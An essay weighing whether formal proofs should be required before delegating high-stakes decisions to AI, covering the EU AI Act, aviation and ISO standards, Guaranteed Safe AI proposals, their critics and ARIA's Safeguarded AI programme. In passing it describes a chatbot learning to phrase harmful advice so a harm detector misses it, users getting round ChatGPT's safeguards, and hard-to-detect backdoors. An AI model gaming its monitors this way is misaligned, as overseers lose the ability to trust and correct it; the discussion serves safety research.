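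No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the EU's member states gave final approval in June to a package of changes delaying them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

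The package also took machinery out of the rules that apply directly, which Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI should brake when someone steps in front of it, but fails to recognise the person. Braking is a delegated decision that leaves no time for review. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. They fear a gap until then, because technical standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft either, and EASA is using NPA 2025-07 to bring the Act's requirements into aviation law.

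### ISO/IEC 24029-2

One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), does deal with proof. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers stability, sensitivity to input changes, the states a controlled system can reach, and which inputs affect the output most (relevance).

The methods include constraint solvers and techniques that bound whole sets of inputs at once. The standard is voluntary, and it leaves others to decide which systems need such an assessment and what result is good enough. A company could follow it carefully and conclude that its network is not robust. A newer ISO/IEC draft, DTS 42119-3, places formal methods alongside simulation and evaluation, as a complement to testing rather than a replacement.

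The rules compare as follows:

| Rule or standard | Guarantee | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation failure rates | Probability, for equipment faults | Accepted in place of some software tests |
| EASA's learning assurance | Probability and stability | Optional, and still being explored |
| NPA 2025-07 (draft) | Measured accuracy and robustness in a stated domain | No duty in EASA's description |
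| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Whatever the network's own requirements specify | Unmentioned in the outline by Bezzecchi and colleagues |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, with robustness "as resilient as possible" | Unmentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Stability, sensitivity and reachable states | The subject of the standard, whose use is voluntary |

None of these rules requires a fixed output range, or an error bound that holds for every input, as a general condition of approval. In aviation, however, a manufacturer can include either in a particular system's requirements, and must then produce evidence that the system meets it.

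## Should proof be a condition of delegation?

Some researchers would go further than these rules and require a formal proof before anyone delegates decisions to the most dangerous AI systems. Their case has four premises:

1. People should delegate a high-stakes decision only if they have strong grounds for expecting failure to be rare.
2. Testing can't supply such grounds when failures must be very rare, or when the system may meet inputs unlike those tested.
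3. Proven limits on a system's outputs and errors can supply them.
4. Developers can obtain such proofs.

If the first three premises are true and the last is false, requiring proof effectively bans delegation. Whether a ban would be acceptable depends on who would make the decision instead and how well they would make it.

### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the strictest proposal. Powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and other dangerous devices would also require a proof before acting. People would write the specifications with help from AI. An AI could write the program and its proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Such a checker can be tiny (one has 300 lines of Python), and even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem.

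They propose that a network learn how to do a task, and that AI tools then turn what it learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They don't propose verifying today's large networks directly because they consider the workings of those networks too messy.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept a wider range of guarantees, including a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee. They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

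| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

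*Vancomycert*, the proof about antibiotic doses, would probably reach level 9 for its verifier because it completely rules out an overdose within its model. Its specification would reach only level 3 because it is a hand-written limit on one kind of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers above some threshold of risk or capability. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their own requirement to drug approval, but the comparison partly weakens their case because regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence rather than proof.

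### People decide without proof

We don't require formal proof of a surgeon's reliability before an operation. Doug Smith (2026), in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, argues that we can't guarantee that a person will never cross a red line, and that we can't guarantee it of a neural network for the same reasons. If he is right, requiring certainty would hold AI to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

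Suppose a clinician has misdiagnosed 10 of 500 patients, or 2%, and a network has a proven error limit of 3% on patients from the same population. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 2% is an estimate and the 3% is a ceiling. With only 500 cases, the clinician's true rate could be as high as 3.4%, at 95% confidence, while the network's could be 1%. The proof rules out an error rate above 3% for the network, but the hospital has to try both on the same cases to find out which is more accurate.

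If the network's true misdiagnosis rate is 1% and the clinician's is 2%, refusing to delegate for lack of a proof leads to 100 extra misdiagnoses per 10,000 patients. Any assessment of a proof requirement should count those patients, although they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty machine.

However, the risks can differ even when error rates are equal, because copies of one system share their errors. Suppose 1,000 patients in 100,000 have a rare disease. If one clinician in ten fails to recognise it, about 100 of these patients get the wrong diagnosis, and a second opinion would correct most of them. If every hospital uses the same network and that network misses the disease, all 1,000 get the wrong diagnosis, and a second copy gives the same answer. The network's overall error rate would still be 1% if it diagnosed everyone else correctly.

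Once someone finds a shared fault, one update can repair every copy of the AI, whereas clinicians have to learn individually. Shared errors are therefore worst when they take a long time to discover or can't be undone.

People can also be questioned and held responsible. A clinician can explain a diagnosis to a patient or an inquiry, and can lose a licence over it. This difference is a reason to make some person or company answerable for what the system does. It doesn't support requiring proof, because a proof doesn't provide anyone to question about a case or hold responsible.

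Institutions can't guarantee how people will behave, so they already limit what any one person can do. A bank cannot prove that a clerk is honest, so it caps the payments the clerk can make and requires a second signature above the cap. It can impose the same cap on an AI agent, using a run-time check that has been proved sound. Smith's comparison with people, if we accept it, is a reason not to demand a proof about the network's judgement, but it doesn't weaken the case for proven limits on what the network can do.

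### When testing is enough

Testing cannot confirm that a system meets a billion-hour reliability target, as the arithmetic of rare failures showed. Dalrymple and colleagues add that testers may not look where attackers will. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

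The world can also change in response to the system. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers might then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The test result would then be a poor guide to the next million miles.

Proof matters little when errors are cheap. Suppose a company pays 100,000 expense claims a year, and having a person review each one costs £3. The company tests an AI system on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no mistakes, so it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A run-time check caps every payment at £200. At a 1% error rate, the system would make about 1,000 wrong payments a year and lose at most £200,000, even if the company recovered nothing. Reviewing every claim would cost £300,000. The company doesn't need a proof about the network in this case, although the calculation depends on the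 cap.

The premise about testing is therefore strongest where a mistake is irreversible or where someone is trying to cause one. Even there, proof is not the only alternative to trial and error. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models, tested materials and generous safety margins, not formal proofs. The history therefore supports requiring a theory of why a system works more strongly than it supports requiring a formal proof.

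### Proofs about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) challenges the premise that proofs supply strong grounds. Its main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that internal bugs would not make its onboard software fail. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

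About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is well worth having on an expensive mission but far from a guarantee of success.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. Suppose a machine is safe below 60 °C. A model that only shows the temperature will stay below 50 °C is enough to prove the machine safe, even if nobody can predict the actual temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model would include a set of things a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them.

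The reply is sound, and verifiers already use the same idea when they compute a bound wider than the true output range. But too much caution can make a system useless. If a car's model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the car can never drive past one at normal speed. In the vancomycin example, allowing for uncertainty about how patients absorb the drug left no dose that could pass the check. Assuming a narrower set of possibilities makes the system useful again, but the guarantee then depends on evidence that people and drugs behave as assumed.

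Doubts about the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second. The guaranteed probability of safety is 92% after a day but only about 7% after 30 days. The real probability may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause harm, but the proof can't establish that it is.

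Ammann therefore suggests guarantees that cover short periods. At the end of each period, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for the next one. Meanwhile, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a backup if the two don't match. This answers much of Dickson's objection for machines that have a safe mode. It helps less when a decision does its harm before the monitor can detect anything, such as releasing a confidential file.

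Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The wiring might differ from the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no machine to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the long term, they propose verifying the hardware as well, starting with simple parts such as sensors and memory.

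### Proofs of the wrong statement

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dickson objects that predicting whether a new virus would harm people means simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

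Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A manufacturer could plausibly prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list would still pass. The two sides are partly arguing about different specifications. Proving that the machine rejects listed sequences looks feasible, but proving that its product is harmless is far out of reach.

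Medicine has the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system specified to diagnose diseases precisely from a patient's symptoms, using a model of the human body. Nobody has such a model, as the example of tumour scans showed. Replacing a vague idea such as "harmful advice" with something measurable is also risky. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system is optimised against it. For example, a chatbot trained to get low scores from a harm detector may learn to phrase harmful advice in ways the detector misses.

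For some machines, a better answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even though nobody can define what counts as correctly identifying a pedestrian in every image. To prove that a car avoids collisions, however, they still need a limit on how often, or in what circumstances, its cameras miss people. Without a definition of a pedestrian, that limit has to come from tests. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the tests, but it does show exactly how good the cameras have to be.

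Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should state which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Even CompCert, a well-known verified compiler, and the seL4 microkernel had bugs. Readers used to assume that the properties were worth proving, because proofs took so much work and researchers had reputations to protect. Keles estimates that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, so that assumption is no longer safe.

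A law that simply demands verification has a serious problem, because a company could comply by proving only that its dosing network always returns a number between 0 and 1. The law, or a regulator, would have to name the property to be proved.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult work has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the example of the file-reading function supports it, because the function was proved safe and was still unsafe in ordinary use.

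There is a theoretical limit to how far AI could take over the specifications too. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the translator has to resolve ambiguities. The theorem concerns a method that would work for every text, so it doesn't show that good specifications are impossible. A doctor and an engineer can still agree on what "no more than 20 units" means, and can ask each other when they are unsure. The result is a reason to keep people involved in checking specifications.

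In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more radical objection. They argued that people come to trust a proof through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to the proofs that AI now produces in bulk. The argument is only partly convincing for delegation. A hospital needs the theorem about overdoses to be true, and a small proof checker can confirm that even if nobody reads the proof. But people are still needed to notice that the theorem allows a system to give no antibiotic at all.

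### Whether developers can obtain the proofs

The remaining premise, that such proofs are obtainable, is false for today's largest models. Verifiers cannot yet prove even simple stability properties of a complete language model. In a published comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that developers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, which is a different task from analysing existing systems.

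Progress on code supports Omohundro's position. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI generated formally verified programs in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In 2026, AI systems proved security properties of more than a hundred real software libraries. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but expected the main obstacles to be modelling and specification. Two years later that still looks right, because the successes concern properties that people can state exactly, such as "this program never crashes".

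Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because restricting ourselves to verified programs would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro disagree, arguing that neural networks are exceptional at learning but have no special advantage after training, so ordinary code that does the same thing could run just as well.

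Extracting a neural network's knowledge as readable code is plausible for a task like sorting a list, where a short program exists. Nobody has shown that it works for recognising faces or conversing, and Tegmark only conjectures that more intelligent networks will yield a larger share of their knowledge as code. Even if the conjecture is right, a readable program for recognising pedestrians would still lack a specification. If it is wrong, a strict proof requirement would exclude the most capable systems, and developers who escaped the rule would have a large advantage.

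### What Gödel's theorems rule out

Both sides appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel. Tegmark and Omohundro use his completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

The conclusion follows if the axioms describe the computer exactly. But "no proof exists" is a much stronger claim than "nobody has found a proof". A network can have so many cases that a proof exists but is too long for anyone to write down. A violation can be just as hard to find. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system without a known proof is unsafe, or that an attacker could break it.

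Critics prefer to cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems. *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit* (Harper, 2026) summarises these as a proof that mathematics cannot fully explain itself. *The Verification Gap* combines them with Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The essay concludes that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible. In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. NIST presents it as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

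Impossibility results of this kind rule out a method that works for every system but still allow proofs about particular systems. For example, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts down from ten to zero does. This limit doesn't apply to a fixed network with a finite set of inputs, where the only obstacle is the computation needed to try them all.

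A regulator could require developers to prove that their AI systems are safe, even though Rice's theorem rules out a program that correctly classifies every system as safe or unsafe. The regulator would only have to check the proofs submitted and reject every system without a valid one, including some that are in fact safe.

Requiring proof is compatible with the advice to monitor and update, but updates make the requirement harder to meet. A company that patches its network every week would need a new proof each time, unless the guarantee rests on a run-time check.

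### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was close to making proof a condition of delegation. The programme aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's outputs against a specification and a world model.

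According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools that help AI agents produce formal proofs. The programme also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

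The decision to stop pursuing a consensus was a judgement about politics and timing, so it is not evidence that the technical approach failed. The choice of cybersecurity fits what the critics said, since "nobody can log in without valid credentials" is much easier to specify than "nobody comes to harm". An earlier US military research programme offers an encouraging precedent, because its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

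Ammann lists several open problems, including Dickson's question of how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to the system in use, and how the people affected should decide what risk is acceptable. A verifier might prove that a grid controller causes a blackout at most once in ten years, but it can't determine whether that is acceptable. The programme hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices. For now, a government that required a full proof of safety in those fields would mostly be prohibiting delegation, but developers could already meet a requirement to prove a payment cap or a maximum dose.
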